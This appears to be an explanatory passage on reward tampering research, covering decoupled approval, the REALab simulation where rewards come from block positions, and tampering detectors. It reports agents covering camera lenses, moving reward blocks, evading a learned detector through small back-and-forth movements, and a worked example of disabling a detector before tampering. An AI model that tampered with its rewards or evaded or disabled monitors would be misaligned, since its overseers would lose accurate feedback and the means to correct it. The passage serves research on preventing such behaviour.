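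Suppose the overseer's approval is 1 for cleaning and 0 for covering the lens, but covering the lens adds 10 to the next feedback. These numbers come from a two-action test that Uesato and colleagues ran.

| What the robot does | Feedback if it asks about cleaning | Feedback if it asks about covering |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans | 1 | 0 |
| Covers the lens | 11 | 10 |

In ordinary training, the robot always asks about the action it takes, so it compares feedback of 1 for cleaning with 10 for covering and learns to cover the lens. With decoupled approval, let $p$ be the probability that it covers the lens. The average feedback is then $1 + 10p$ for a question about cleaning and $10p$ for one about covering. Cleaning scores 1 higher whatever $p$ is. Covering the lens still raises the feedback, but by the same amount for both questions.

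The general proof assumes that the corruption is a number $c_{s'}$ that depends on the state $s'$ the robot reaches, and not on its question. If $\delta(s,k)$ is the true approval, the policy's parameters change by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\big(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s).$$

Because the robot draws $a$ and $k$ independently, the average contribution of the corruption is a product:

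$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

The last factor is zero because it equals the gradient of $\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, and the probabilities always sum to 1. The average update is therefore the same as it would be without corruption.

The agent's actions and questions can become correlated during training, even though neither draw influences the other. Uesato and colleagues also built a version for Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate of each action's value. As those estimates change, there are periods when the agent both covers the lens often and asks about covering often, so the extra 10 points arrive more often with questions about covering. To correct for this, the researchers made updates larger for questions the agent was less likely to ask. The agent mostly favoured the desired action in 98 of 100 runs of the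 two-action test with the correction, 15 without it, and none with ordinary approval.

### Rewards stored in blocks

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built *REALab*, a three-dimensional simulated world for testing such methods. Most simulations deliver the reward through a channel that the agent cannot affect, but in REALab the feedback is the distance between two blocks in the same room as the agent. A program sets the distance at each step, and the agent can change it by pushing, carrying or throwing the blocks. Moving one block distorts the feedback for a single step, while moving the other distorts all later feedback.

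In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point and can unlock a door to reach a large one worth 10, which ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
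| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary rewards, through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks, so its 6% rate is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The policy gradient agent with decoupled approval disturbed them no more often than that. The agent with ordinary rewards went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples.

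Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval for single steps, even without decoupling. Agents with ordinary approval had no reason to walk across the room to the blocks, but they picked up a block when collecting apples brought them next to it. Decoupling made a difference at those moments. In a second task, the overseer disapproved of tampering, and all the approval agents tampered in at most 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, so the result is weak evidence about decoupling's effect.

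These results come from only two training runs per method. The overseer was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, and it answered questions over about 100 million steps. No real project would have such an overseer. A human overseer could answer far fewer questions and would have to judge actions the agent never took, which is harder than judging what happened.

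Uesato and colleagues concede that their assumption about corruption is too strong for many real settings. Covering a lens usually replaces the feedback instead of adding to it. If covering the lens sets the next feedback to a constant $m$ for either question, the averages in the example become $(1-p) + pm$ for cleaning and $pm$ for covering. Cleaning still scores higher, but only by $1-p$, so the robot learns more slowly the more often it tampers. If the cloth stays on permanently, every question gets the same answer and the robot learns nothing.

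An action that improves only its own ratings is more dangerous. Suppose the robot puts up a notice telling the overseer that covered lenses last longer. While the notice is up, the rating for covering rises to 10 and the rating for cleaning stays at 1. If the robot puts it up as part of covering the lens, the average feedback is 1 for cleaning and $10p$ for covering, so training favours covering once $p$ exceeds 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupled approval can still work if the agent rarely takes such actions, but they leave the proof to later research. REALab does not strictly satisfy their assumption either, yet the method worked there.

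### Penalties and the detectors behind them

Designers could keep ordinary training and subtract points for tampering. Osei's penalty for covering dirt and the penalty for pressing the reset button worked in small grids, where the software recorded both acts without error. In REALab, Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering, using labelled examples of tampering and honest behaviour. They subtracted points in proportion to the network's estimated probability that the agent was tampering, and ended the episode if that probability exceeded 50%.

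When tested on an ordinary agent that it had not seen in training, the detector caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained against the detector eventually learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. That agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without the detector ending the episode. Its true score was 1.2, hardly better than the score without a detector.

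This agent evaded the detector without altering it. An agent that can alter it has an easier task, because the detector is then one more sensor whose reading affects the reward. In the example of the office with four messes, the robot loses 30 points by cleaning and 8 by covering the lens. Suppose it can disable the detector in five steps before it covers the lens. The messes stay visible during those steps, so its total is

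$$-8 - 5 \times 4 = -28,$$

which still beats cleaning. A larger fine does not help, because the robot never pays it. If the robot would otherwise cover the lens and risk the fine, raising the fine only gives it more reason to disable the detector first.

Uesato and colleagues suggest combining a detector with decoupled approval, so that training does not favour the tampering that the detector misses. Developers can also keep the detector out of the reward and use it only to decide whether to release the agent, as long as they have not already trained the agent against it.
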